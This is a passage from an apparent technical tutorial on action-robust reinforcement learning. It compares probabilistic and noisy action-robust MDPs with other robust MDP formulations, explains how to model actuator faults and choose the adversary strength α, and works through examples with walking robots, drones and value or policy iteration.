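It also matters whether the disturbance stays the same over time. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with a fixed but unknown probability, while wind keeps changing. A policy that depends only on the present state has to treat the two alike. Suppose the drone should hold still, its reward is minus the square of the executed action, and α is 0.2. If the disturbance is unknown, the best command is 0, and the reward can fall to −0.04 per step. If the disturbance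 always adds 0.2, a command of −0.25 cancels it exactly, and a policy with memory could learn to use that command within a few steps.

### How far the adversary can push

The distortion is the executed action minus the commanded one, or α(ā − a). When actions run from −1 to 1, it lies between

−α(1 + a) and α(1 − a)

At a = 0 the adversary can push by α in either direction. At full command, a = 1, the range is −2α to 0. The adversary cannot drive the motor past its limit, but it can hold it back by twice as much as it could move an idle motor. The executed action at full command is thus at least

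(1 − α) × 1 + α × (−1) = 1 − 2α

This is the agent's control authority, the torque it can guarantee whatever the adversary does. It is 80% of full torque at α = 0.1 and 60% at α = 0.2. At α = 0.5 it is zero, because the adversary can cancel any command by picking its exact opposite. Above 0.5, the adversary can reverse the motor even when the agent commands full torque.

The formula assumes that zero lies in the middle of the actuator's range. More generally, the adversary can reduce a full command by up to α times the width of the range. For a motor that turns both ways, that width is twice the maximum torque, which gives the factor of 2. A throttle runs from 0 to 1, so full command guarantees a thrust of 1 − α, which is half of full thrust at α = 0.5. At zero command, however, the adversary can open the throttle to α. Matching α to a real fault therefore requires knowing where zero lies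 in the actuator's range.

A simpler model adds a disturbance δ to each coordinate of the action, with the same bound ε on its size whatever the command. Nie and colleagues use this model, with ε between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the task. The table compares it with the NR-MDP at α = 0.2, assuming the actuator clips actions to its limits.

| Command | Executed, NR-MDP with α = 0.2 | Executed, additive with ε = 0.2 | Executed, additive with ε = 0.4 |
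|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

No single ε reproduces the NR-MDP column. Setting ε = α matches the column at zero command but leaves the agent too strong at full command, where the additive model guarantees 1 − ε. Matching the column at full command requires ε = 2α, which makes the adversary twice as strong at zero command as it is in the NR-MDP.

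The NR-MDP can nevertheless be written as an additive model. Its executed action is (1 − α)a plus a push αā, which can take any value from −α to α regardless of a. This is the additive model with ε = α, except that the motor also delivers only a fraction 1 − α of the commanded action. If the desired action is moderate, the agent can compensate by commanding more. With α = 0.2, for example, it can centre the executed action on 0.4 by commanding 0.5, but it cannot centre it on anything above 0.8.

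An agent can guarantee at least as much in the additive model with ε = α as in the NR-MDP, by never commanding more than 1 − α, but the reverse is false. With the squared reward and ε = 0.2, always picking 1 guarantees 0.64 in the additive model and 0.36 in the NR-MDP. Choosing by a hidden coin flip raises the guarantee in the additive model to 0.82, so the order of moves matters there too.

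## How the two models relate to robust MDPs

A robust MDP takes the worst case over a set of models, while the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP take it over an adversary's actions. Tessler and colleagues state that the PR-MDP is nevertheless a special case of the robust MDP. This is because fixing the adversary's action b in each state gives one model. The agent's action a then leads to the next state with probabilities (1 − α) P(· | s, a) + α P(· | s, b) in a PR-MDP and P(· | s, (1 − α) a + α b) in an NR-MDP.

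The rewards change in the same way. Once the adversary has chosen a value of b for each state, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. The uncertainty set contains every MDP the adversary can produce this way and, if the adversary may randomise, their weighted averages within each state.

The walking robot falls 10% of the time when it strides, never when it shuffles and always when it dives. At α = 0.1, a PR-MDP adversary that picks "dive" raises the risk of a fall to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19% for an agent that strides, and to 10% for one that shuffles. If the adversary picks "shuffle" instead, the risks are 9% and zero. The designer doesn't have to specify these combined risks, because they follow from α and the effects of the robot's own actions.

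### One choice per state or one per action

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the model in each state independently of its choices in other states. It is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can also choose independently for each of the agent's actions within a state. The sets above are s-rectangular but generally not (s,a)-rectangular, because a single b changes the outcomes of all the agent's actions.

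An MDP from Grand-Clément's notes shows why this matters. One action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and the other action has the two probabilities swapped. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always picks the same action may never reach the good state, but an agent that chooses by tossing a coin reaches it half the time whatever p is. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, each action would have its own p. The adversary could then make both actions lead to the bad state, so tossing a coin would not help.

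The standard results on randomised policies come from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013). As *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) recounts, randomising can improve the worst case when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, but not when it is (s,a)-rectangular. In the s-rectangular case, robust value iteration finds an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time.

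The PR-MDP has a deterministic optimal policy even though its uncertainty set is only s-rectangular. Its adversary gains nothing from seeing the agent's action, so it would gain nothing from choosing a different b for each action. The larger, (s,a)-rectangular set therefore has the same robust value, so a deterministic policy is enough.

In the NR-MDP the most harmful b can depend on a, so the larger set can have a lower robust value. An adversary that sees the agent's action first can likewise choose b separately for each a. In the squared-reward example, 0.64 is therefore the robust value of the s-rectangular set, and 0.36 is that of the (s,a)-rectangular set. More generally, Grand-Clément pairs s-rectangular sets with simultaneous-move games and (s,a)-rectangular sets with perfect-information games. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) uses the second pairing to prove that (s,a)-rectangular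 robust MDPs have deterministic optimal policies even when the goal is the long-run average reward.

An optimal randomised policy can play some actions more often than others. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies adversaries with a fixed budget of model error to spread over all the actions in a state. If the agent always took the same action, the adversary could put the whole budget on it. When the budget limits the sum of squared errors, the best policy plays actions with a positive advantage (the amount by which an action's value exceeds that of the state) in proportion to that advantage, and never plays the rest. With advantages of 3, 1 and −2, it would play the first action 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never.

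The sets must also be convex for the usual theory to apply. Grand-Clément proves that an agent facing a closed, bounded and convex s-rectangular set needs no memory, but that memory can help if the set is not convex. The set of an NR-MDP is generally not convex unless the adversary may randomise. For example, the drone that should hold still can use memory to cancel a constant push, but memory does not help if the adversary may toss a coin at every step to choose between pushes of 0.2 and −0.2.

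Rectangularity itself adds pessimism, because it lets the adversary choose independently in each state. A robot carrying a heavy load is heavy in every state, but the adversary in either model can make it seem heavy when it accelerates and light when it brakes. An uncertainty set that forced the adversary to keep the weight the same in every state would describe the load better. But that set would not be rectangular, and Wiesemann and colleagues proved that finding an optimal policy for general uncertainty sets is NP-hard.

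### Rewards and transitions must change together

The formula Tessler and colleagues print for the equivalent robust MDP defines a set of transition models and a set of reward functions, and minimises over both. It allows the adversary to take the reward from one action and the transition from another. Their appendix requires both to come from the same action, and without this requirement, the statement that a PR-MDP is a robust MDP of the printed form is false.

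For example, suppose a robot can sell its cargo now for 10, which ends the run, or carry it one step further for a payment with a discounted value of 10. Both actions have a q-value of 10, so a slip from one to the other does not change the expected return, and the value of the PR-MDP is 10 for every α.

If the adversary can choose the reward and the transition separately, it combines the immediate reward from carrying, which is zero, with the transition from selling, which ends the run. A slip then earns nothing now or later, although neither of the robot's actions has that result. At α = 0.1, the value falls to 9. If the robot were offered a guaranteed 9.5 instead of facing this choice, it should refuse in the PR-MDP but would accept under the printed formula.

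The delivery robot has the same problem on its ledge. If the adversary chooses the cost and the next state separately, it can impose the cost of a fall and still leave the robot on the ledge, where it can fall again. At α = 0.1, this raises the expected cost of the ledge route from 8.13 to 10. The robot also switches to the inland route at α = 0.033 instead of just above 0.04.

The remedy is a single set of pairs, each containing a transition model and its matching rewards. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines robust MDPs this way. By that definition, both the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP are robust MDPs. The printed formula still gives a valid lower bound on the PR-MDP's value. The bound is exact if rewards do not depend on the action, or if the same adversary action always minimises both the reward term and the transition term.

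### Contamination and total variation

The PR-MDP resembles a model from robust statistics in which an arbitrary distribution contaminates a small share of the data. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, applied this idea to transitions. With probability α (they write R), the next state comes from any distribution q the adversary likes:

(1 − α) P(· | s, a) + α q

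The worst q puts all its probability on the worst state in the whole MDP. The backup becomes

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − α) Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + γα min v ]

where the last minimum runs over all states. The PR-MDP adversary, by contrast, can only cause transitions that some action in the present state could cause. It can also change the reward, which contamination leaves alone.

A third model allows every transition law within a total-variation distance α of the nominal one. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The table compares the three models for the walking robot at α = 0.1. The best policy in every row is to stride.

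| Model | Risk of a fall when striding | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| PR-MDP, robot can stride or shuffle | 9% to 10% | 10.50 |
| PR-MDP, robot can also dive | 9% to 19% | 6.64 |
| Contamination | 9% to 19% | 7.38 |
| Total-variation ball | 0% to 20% | 7.14 |

The contamination model gives the same value whether or not the robot can dive, because its adversary can put the robot on the floor without using any of the robot's actions. If the robot can dive, the PR-MDP gives a lower value than the contamination model, because a dive also loses the reward for that step.

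Wang and Zou note that the contamination set lies inside the total-variation ball of the same radius, as the table illustrates. (They conclude that the ball is less conservative, which is the wrong way round, since a larger set can only lower the worst case.)

Contamination and the PR-MDP can also lead to opposite choices. Suppose that the delivery robot incurs the cost of 20 on arriving at the bottom of the drop. A contaminated transition can send it there from anywhere, including the inland route. Both routes are then equally dangerous per move, so the shorter one is better. At α = 0.1 the ledge still costs 8.13, but the inland route costs 12.29 instead of 5.56. Under contamination, the robot should take the ledge at every α in the earlier table, whereas in the PR-MDP it should go inland once α exceeds about 0.04. Contamination is the better model if something like a forklift could wreck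 the robot anywhere in the building, and the PR-MDP is better if the main danger is the robot's own wrong moves.

Total variation can also measure the distance between policies. Liu and colleagues describe the PR-MDP as a set of executed policies around the agent's policy, and show that every policy in the set is within total-variation distance α of the agent's. If the agent's policy is deterministic, the set contains every policy within that distance. Any such policy gives the agent's chosen action a probability of at least 1 − α, and the adversary in a PR-MDP can distribute the rest over the actions in any way.

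For a randomised policy, the ball is larger than the set of policies the PR-MDP allows. Suppose the agent picks each of two actions with probability ½, the second action is worse, and α is 0.2. In the PR-MDP, both probabilities shrink to 0.4 and the adversary adds the remaining 0.2 to the second action, which gives (0.4, 0.6). In the ball, the adversary can move 0.2 directly from the first action to the second, which gives (0.3, 0.7). If the actions are worth 10 and 4, the worst-case value is 6.4 in the PR-MDP and 5.8 in the ball.

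The optimal robust value is still the same in both models. Compared with the PR-MDP, the ball can only lower the value of a randomised policy and does not change the value of a deterministic one, so the deterministic policy that is optimal in the PR-MDP is also optimal for the ball. The difference affects algorithms that evaluate randomised policies during training, because the ball penalises these policies more.

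### What the action models gain

Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the designer has to supply only α instead of an uncertainty set. Some robust methods require much more. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, start from a confidence region for every state-action pair. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, describe a common kind of uncertainty set with a separate limit on the error for each pair.

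Needing only one parameter does not distinguish the action models, because other models also need only one. The contamination model is an example, and *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it because the exact uncertainty set is rarely known in practice. Roy's team could also use a single parameter by giving every region the same radius.

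The more distinctive advantage is that the machine's own actions determine the shape of the uncertainty set. The actuators could produce every disturbance in the set, and a simulator can reproduce each one by executing a different action, with no change to its physics. The adversary also has to search only the actions available in the current state, whereas a contamination adversary has to find the worst state in the whole state space, which is difficult when states are continuous.

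A drawback is that α has no statistical meaning. Wiesemann and colleagues build their uncertainty set from past observations so that it contains the true model with a chosen probability, say 95%. The resulting policy performs at least as well as its worst case over that set with at least 95% confidence. A designer who sets α to 0.1 by judgement has no comparable assurance.

### What no action can imitate

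In the first robust MDP of the walking-robot example, a weak knee could raise the risk of a fall while striding from 10% to 20%. If the robot can only stride or shuffle, no α can represent this fault, because neither action carries a risk above 10%. Striding is optimal in the PR-MDP for every α below 1, but with the weak knee it is worth 7.14, while shuffling is worth 10.

Whether a fault lies in the uncertainty set depends on what counts as an action. A weak knee can lie outside the set when the policy chooses gaits. If the policy chose joint torques instead, a weak knee would produce a smaller torque, which is itself an available action, so the fault could lie inside the set.

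Perturbing actions also cannot reproduce every change in mass. Suppose a motor pushes a cart along a level, frictionless track. If the cart becomes 25% heavier, each command produces 80% of the expected acceleration. The adversary in an NR-MDP with α = 0.2 can reproduce this by always picking 0. If the cart becomes 20% lighter, each command produces 125% of the expected acceleration, and the adversary can reproduce this only for commands up to about 0.44. At full command, it would need more force than the motor can produce.

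The heavier cart is outside the PR-MDP's set for every α below 1. Every model in that set gives the nominal outcome a probability of at least 1 − α, but the heavier cart never reaches the nominal outcome when it accelerates. Contamination and total-variation balls exclude it for the same reason.

A ball based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common choice, also excludes the heavier cart. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is infinite if the new one allows an outcome that the nominal one rules out. A KL ball of any finite size around a simulator with no randomness therefore contains only the simulator itself. Wasserstein balls, which are based on how far outcomes move, can include the heavier cart, as well as shifts in directions the actuators cannot push.

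Those directions matter for walking robots. A four-legged robot with twelve joint motors has 36 position and velocity variables, including those for the motion of its body. In a single step, small changes to the motor torques can shift the next state in at most twelve independent directions. A gust against the torso or a slipping foot can shift the state in other directions. Over several steps the adversary can push the robot further off course, but only along paths that the robot's motors could have produced.

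Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, object more broadly to training against an adversary or a collection of perturbed simulators. They argue that in practice such methods test only a limited number of alternative models, and the worst model may lie between them. This criticism is fair if the aim is to cover a whole KL ball. It is weaker against a PR-MDP or NR-MDP, because an adversary that plays optimally finds the worst case in the model's own, smaller set.

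Their method combines a KL ball with a group of simulators with different physical parameters, and gives more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly. This can cover changes that no action could reproduce, but the designer must again decide which parameters to vary and by how much.

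## Choosing a model and its strength for a real actuator

The choice between the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP depends on how the machine's actuators fail. A designer can identify the fault by logging the commands alongside what the actuators deliver. The type of fault determines whether either model can represent it and how large α has to be. The designer should then check that the machine could still do its job against an adversary of that strength.

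### Measuring and naming the fault

The log should record the command and the delivered action on the same scale, for example from −1 (full torque backwards) to 1 (full torque forwards). Even a healthy actuator trails its command, so the raw difference between the two exaggerates the fault. Varga and Ossmann, in *LPV model-based robust diagnosis of flight actuator faults*, deal with this on aircraft control surfaces by first predicting how a healthy actuator would move:

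rate of movement = gain × (commanded position − actual position)

The gain varies with the force of the air on the surface. A difference between the actual and predicted movement is evidence of a fault. Because the prediction is imperfect, fast manoeuvres also produce a difference. The alarm threshold therefore has to be higher, and small faults can go undetected.

Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, survey methods for keeping a machine under control after a part fails. They describe faults in each actuator with one formula:

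delivered action = σa + (1 − σ)ū

Here σ is 1 for a healthy actuator and 0 for a total failure, and ū is an offset that the controller cannot influence. With σ = 1 − α, the formula has the same form as the NR-MDP's, but ū results from the fault, whereas the NR-MDP's adversary chooses its action to do harm.

The table lists the standard faults, with actions between −1 and 1.

| Fault | Delivered action for a command a | Suitable model | α needed to cover every command |
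|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated slips | a, except for an occasional wrong action | PR-MDP | chance of a slip per step |
| Noise | a plus a random error of at most β | additive model with ε = β | 1 in the NR-MDP |
| Bias | a + β | additive model with ε = β | 1 in the NR-MDP |
| Loss of effectiveness | ka | NR-MDP | (1 − k)/2 |
| Saturation | a, but never beyond ±c | NR-MDP | (1 − c)/2 |
| Dead | 0 | usually neither | 0.5 in the NR-MDP |
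| Stuck | a fixed value v | neither | 0.5 to 1, depending on v |
| Runaway | one end of the range | neither | 1 |
| Delay | an earlier command | neither | up to 1, depending on how fast commands change |

Lasting losses of torque are the most studied actuator faults in road vehicles. Of the 172 publications reviewed in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (Stolte, 2021), 66 considered a drive or brake actuator with zero torque and 54 considered a reduced torque range. Only 15 considered a constant unwanted torque, and faults that varied over time were rare.

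Which row applies can depend on how the action is defined. If a steering motor loses all torque, the forces between tyre and road turn the wheel. This fault counts as a dead motor if the action is a torque, but if the action is a steering angle, the delivered angle can be anything. Stolte treats a burst tyre separately from actuator faults because it changes how the vehicle itself responds.

### Which faults the NR-MDP covers

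Suppose an actuator delivers u when the agent commands a. To imitate it, the adversary in an NR-MDP must pick

ā = (u − (1 − α)a) / α

The model covers the fault if this value lies between −1 and 1 for every command.

To imitate an actuator with effectiveness k, which delivers u = ka, the adversary must pick ā = (k − 1 + α)a/α. This is hardest at full command, a = 1, where the required ā reaches its limit of −1 when k = 1 − 2α. The model therefore covers every effectiveness from 1 − 2α up to 1. A motor at 70% effectiveness needs α = 0.15, and one at 10%, like the weakened motors in the Go2 simulations, needs α = 0.45.

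The condition for a torque cap is the same, c ≥ 1 − 2α, because the gap between commanded and delivered torque is again largest at full command. *Fault tolerant funnel control for uncertain linear systems* (2019) combines the two faults in a simulated Boeing 737. One actuator gradually loses half its effectiveness, then its input saturates at 1, so it can deliver no more than 0.5. If 1 is also the largest command, α = 0.25 covers every stage of this decline.

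Bias is harder to cover. To reproduce an actuator that delivers a + β, the adversary must choose ā = a + β/α, which stays within range only for commands up to 1 − β/α. If the bias can have either sign, this limit applies to the magnitude of the command. With α = 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 in either direction, the model covers commands between −0.5 and 0.5. At a command of 0.8, an actuator with a bias of +0.1 delivers 0.9, but the adversary can raise the executed action only to 0.84.

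The NR-MDP therefore misses overshoot near the limits, such as a gripper that closes harder than commanded. Increasing α can cover this bias, but it requires a large value, α = 0.5 for commands up to 0.8. The additive model covers the bias at every command with ε = 0.1. The same applies to bounded noise.

Some actuators are both weak and biased. *Appointed-Time Fault-Tolerant Control for Flexible Hypersonic Vehicles with Unmeasurable States* (2025) models the delivered action as ka + f, where f is an unknown constant. The NR-MDP covers this fault at every command if

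|f| ≤ 1 − k and α ≥ (1 − k + |f|)/2

For example, with k = 0.8 and f = 0.1, α must be at least 0.15. The bias doesn't cause overshoot here because the loss of effectiveness keeps the output below the actuator's limit even with the bias added.

Applied to the formula in Verhaegen and colleagues' survey, the same condition becomes

α ≥ (1 − σ)(1 + |ū|)/2

Setting α to 1 − σ is always enough, but half that value is enough if the offset is zero. For a motor at 70% effectiveness with no offset, setting α to 0.3 instead of 0.15 guarantees the agent only 40% of full torque, although the real motor delivers 70%.

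A stuck actuator has σ = 0. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rudder or aileron can stick anywhere between its two limits. Modeling a rudder stuck at 0.4 of its limit would require α = 0.7, but an adversary that strong could reverse even a full command. The paper instead gives the policy a description of the fault, which a diagnosis module could obtain by comparing commanded and measured positions.

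Delay needs separate treatment because the delivered action depends on an earlier command. With α = 0.2, the adversary in the NR-MDP can turn a command of 0.5 into anything from 0.2 to 0.6. It can therefore imitate a motor that is still executing a previous command of 0.3, but not one that is still executing 0. It would also need to know the previous command, which the state may not include. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) discusses delay separately from the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP. It lists remedies that include training with random delays and predicting the state in which the command will take effect.

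### What coverage guarantees

If the NR-MDP covers a fault and the rest of the model is accurate, a deterministic policy's expected return with the fault is at least its robust value. The fault may appear suddenly, develop slowly or come and go, as long as it stays within the covered range at every step. The guarantee is for the average return, so a single run can still go badly. It is also of little use if the robust value is too low to be acceptable.

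The guarantee can fail for a randomised policy. To imitate a motor with effectiveness 1 − 2α, the adversary has to pick the exact opposite of the agent's action. It can work out that action from the state if the policy is deterministic, but not if the agent randomises and the adversary draws its own action independently.

In the earlier example with a squared reward, choosing between −1 and 1 with a hidden coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.64 at α = 0.2. A motor at 60% effectiveness is within the model's range, but it turns commands of −1 and 1 into −0.6 and 0.6, so the reward is 0.36 either way. For faults like this, the relevant robust value is the one against an adversary that sees the agent's action.

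### Why the PR-MDP misses lasting faults

A motor at 70% effectiveness is outside the PR-MDP's uncertainty set because, like the heavier cart, it never executes a nonzero command exactly.

Lasting faults also violate the model's assumption that a takeover at one step doesn't make another more likely at the next. Liu and colleagues define the set of possible executed policies as a product over states and steps, so the adversary can choose a different action each time. At α = 0.1, the probability that the next ten steps are all takeovers is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A robot that picks fifty actions a second takes ten steps in 0.2 seconds, but it would have to run without stopping for about seven years on average before ten takeovers occurred in a row.

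Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden push. The comparison works better when each action lasts about as long as the push, and even a brief shove can last 0.2 seconds. In the PR-MDP, α also depends on the length of a step. One slip every two seconds means α = 0.01 at fifty actions a second and α = 0.05 at ten. In the NR-MDP, α is a share of the action, so α is the same for a given weak motor at either rate.

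A designer considering the PR-MDP should check whether failures come in bursts. Suppose a loose wire blocks 1% of commands after a success and 90% after a failure. About 9% of commands fail overall, in bursts that last ten steps on average. A PR-MDP with α = 0.09 has the same overall rate, but its average burst lasts only 1.1 steps. Its robust value is no longer a lower bound on the return with the loose wire, because the chance of failure after a failure is far above α. A single α would have to be 0.9 to restore the bound.

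If the controller can tell whether the last command succeeded, the designer can add the outcome to the state and use α = 0.01 after a success and α = 0.9 after a failure. A deterministic policy remains optimal, as in Klima and colleagues' model.

### Setting α from the log

For the PR-MDP, the designer can estimate α by counting slips. Three slips in 1,000 steps give an estimate of 0.003. If the slips are independent, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.008, which is a safer value.

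For the NR-MDP, each reading in the log gives a minimum α. If the command is a and the actuator delivers u, then

α ≥ (a − u)/(1 + a) when u is below a

α ≥ (u − a)/(1 − a) when u is above a

A reading of 0.5 for a command of 0.8 requires α = 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17. The largest α computed from the log covers every reading, but a small overshoot can inflate it. If the actuator delivers 0.97 for a command of 0.95, the formula gives α = 0.4, even though the error is only 2% of full torque and may come from the sensor. The additive model is a better way to handle such readings than increasing α for the whole machine.

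The log provides no evidence about conditions it does not include. If 59 independent tests all stay within the covered range, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar cases fall outside it. However, successive readings from one walk are not independent tests, and tests on a new motor do not show how it will wear. To plan for wear, the designer has to choose the lowest effectiveness k that the policy should tolerate, perhaps from records of older motors, and set α to (1 − k)/2. How well a neural network learns at that strength has to be tested separately.

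Coverage gives the smallest suitable α, but even that α may reduce nominal performance by more than the protection is worth. Verhaegen and colleagues argue that, because faults are rare, it is unreasonable to give up much performance in normal operation to protect against a few of them. For the robot with the suspect knee, shuffling instead of striding loses 0.53 if the knee is sound and gains 2.86 if it is weak, so shuffling has the higher average return only if the chance of a weak knee exceeds about 16%. A designer who cannot accept any fall might choose shuffling at a much lower probability.

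Verhaegen and colleagues also note that a single fixed controller usually suits only faults with small effects. The alternative for severe faults is to detect the fault and switch to another controller, but this takes time, and a wrong diagnosis can make the machine unstable.

### Different strengths for different joints and states

Tessler and colleagues use one α for the whole action. This exaggerates a fault in a single joint. To cover one leg motor at 10% effectiveness, α must be 0.45, and the adversary can then weaken all twelve motors of a four-legged robot to 10% at once. The robot could not stand. If each joint has its own range, the designer can give each its own strength:

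executed action of joint i = (1 − αᵢ)aᵢ + αᵢāᵢ

This works well when the designer knows which joint is likely to fail. If any of the twelve joints could fail, the adversary should choose one at the start and keep to it, but a rectangular uncertainty set cannot impose that restriction. Letting the adversary choose a new joint at every step preserves the theory, but the modeled fault is then unrealistic because it can move from one knee to another fifty times a second.

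In the PR-MDP, a slip replaces the agent's whole action with the adversary's, so all twelve joints slip together. If each joint slipped independently with probability 0.1, the agent's full action would be executed on only 28% of steps. The executed action could then combine the agent's hip torque with the adversary's knee torque. The best hip torque may depend on what the knee does, so the Bellman backup no longer splits into one term for the agent's action and one for the adversary's, and a deterministic policy may not be optimal.

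The strength can also vary with the state. If a motor weakens as it heats up, the designer could include its temperature in the state and set α to 0.05 when the motor is cool and 0.2 when it is hot. The agent then has a reason to keep the motor cool, whereas it could do nothing to reduce a constant α. The backup is still a contraction in both models.

### Clipping the command before the adversary acts

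A policy network can output a number outside the actuator's range, and the program normally clips it to the nearest limit. The adversary's strength depends on when the program does this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) clips the agent's action to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25, then adds them.

Clipping only the sum would let the agent cancel the adversary's push by issuing commands beyond the actuator's range. For example, a raw command of 1.5 plus a push of −0.25 makes 1.25, which clipping reduces to 1, so the push has no effect. If the command is clipped separately, before the push is added, it becomes 1 and the sum is 0.75.

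The problem also occurs in an NR-MDP, which blends the actions. With α = 0.2, a raw command of 1.5 and an adversary action of −1 give 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1, so the agent again gets full torque. A policy trained this way may appear robust when it has only exploited a bug.

If the agent's and the adversary's actions are only clipped separately, their sum in the additive model can reach 1.25, which a real actuator limited to 1 cannot deliver. The designer can also clip the sum, provided that the agent's command has already been clipped. Vinitsky and colleagues call their model an NR-MDP, but it lacks the factor 1 − α on the agent's action, so it is the additive model with ε = 0.25. It covers effectiveness down to 75%. The NR-MDP as Tessler and colleagues define it requires α = 0.125 to do the same.

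### Checking that the task is still possible

Suppose an arm needs 0.7 of its motor's full torque to hold a load. At α = 0.2, the adversary can limit the motor to 0.6 of full torque whatever the agent commands, so the arm drops under every policy. To hold the load, α can be at most (1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15, and lifting it requires a still smaller α. If covering a fault requires a larger α than the task allows, the designer has to reduce the load, fit a stronger motor or stop relying on one policy to handle the fault.

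Modeling a dead actuator requires α = 0.5, at which the agent has no guaranteed control over it. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023) treats the total loss of a robot arm's actuator as a mechanical problem rather than a control problem, and lists repair or an additional actuator as possible remedies. Machines with more actuators than they need can sometimes be controlled after losing one. Verhaegen and colleagues recall United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 that lost the use of all its control surfaces. The crew steered with the throttles of the two wing engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

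The check should therefore cover the whole machine. *Design, Modeling and Control for a Tilt-rotor VTOL UAV* (2022) calculates which combinations of force and torque a drone can still produce after each failure. Losing one motor removes a large part of the set, whether the drone is hovering or cruising. A designer using the NR-MDP can make a similar calculation by reducing each actuator's range to 1 − 2αᵢ of its normal size. If the remaining combinations do not include the forces the task needs, no policy can succeed against an adversary that opposes every command. Even if they do, the task may still fail for other reasons, such as disturbances that arrive faster than the controller can respond.

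A particular controller can also fail at a task that is still possible. Verhaegen and colleagues simulate an unstable system whose controller keeps it on a moving target until the actuator loses half its effectiveness, after which the error grows without limit. With effectiveness k, the stability of the controlled system depends on the polynomial

s² + (1.5k − 1)s + 5k

The system is stable only if both coefficients after s² are positive, so k must be above 2/3. Doubling the controller's output would exactly compensate for the lost half, as long as the actuator does not saturate. Robust training is useful in cases like this, where a better policy exists.

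### When people are the actuators

*Neetyabhas* applies the NR-MDP to a simulated epidemic in a community of 1,000 people. The policymaker's actions are the start and end days of a lockdown and of vaccination for three age groups, and the policy changes every week. The adversary represents people who violate the lockdown. They make up about 10% of the simulated population, which might suggest α = 0.1.

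However, the NR-MDP averages dates rather than the behaviour of different people. If the government orders a lockdown from day 10 and the adversary picks day 100, then at α = 0.1 the lockdown starts on day 19 for everyone. In reality, it would start on day 10 and 10% of people would ignore it. The average better describes officials who carry out an order late. To represent people who ignore the lockdown, the action could be its strictness on a scale from 0 to 1. If 10% of people ignore a full lockdown, its effective strictness is 0.9, which an adversary that always picks 0 reproduces at α = 0.1.

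The paper reports no value for α, so its experiments provide little guidance on how to set it. They compare ordinary learning algorithms with versions that allow for uncertain actions, uncertain states or both, adding noise of 0, 3 or 5% and repeating each setting three times. A version that allowed only for uncertain actions performed best in three of the five scenarios. For two of these three, one with plentiful high-quality masks and the other with plentiful low-quality vaccine, the tables of recommended vaccination days are identical, so at least one is probably a copying error.

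## Solving and learning the models in small problems

After choosing the model and α, the designer has to compute a policy. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, several methods provably find the best policy. The training methods for neural networks approximate these methods.

### Value iteration with a known model

The simplest way to solve a PR-MDP is to repeat the backup until the values stop changing. The only extra work compared with an ordinary MDP is finding the smallest q in each state as well as the largest.

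The walking robot earns 1.85 for a stride, 1 for a shuffle and nothing for a dive, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If all values start at zero, the first three backups give the upright state values of 1.67, 2.88 and 3.76. After 21 backups, its value is within 0.01 of the converged value, 6.14.

Stopping too early is easy when γ is close to 1. If the last backup changed no value by more than d, the remaining error can still be as large as γd / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.99.

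### Policy iteration for the PR-MDP

Tessler and colleagues concentrate on policy iteration because actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and another to estimate returns, build on it. Their Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration (PR-PI) starts with any adversary policy and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy against it. This is an ordinary MDP, so any MDP solver will do.
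2. Compute q from the resulting values, and let the adversary switch to the action with the lowest q in each state.

Suppose the walking robot's adversary begins by always shuffling. The agent's best reply is to shuffle too, which gives a value of 10. Diving has the lowest q, so the adversary switches to it. The agent now does better by striding, which gives a value of 6.14. Diving is still the most harmful action, so the algorithm stops after two rounds.

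Each round takes much more computation than a backup because it solves a whole MDP, but the number of rounds is often small. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2013) proved that for a fixed discount factor, this kind of iteration solves turn-based games in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states and actions. The result applies to a PR-MDP with finitely many actions because the PR-MDP can be rewritten as a turn-based game.

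PR-PI approaches the optimal robust value from above. It reports the return against the current adversary, which may not yet be the worst one. A designer who stopped after the first round would have a shuffling robot with a reported value of 10 but a robust value of 4.74.

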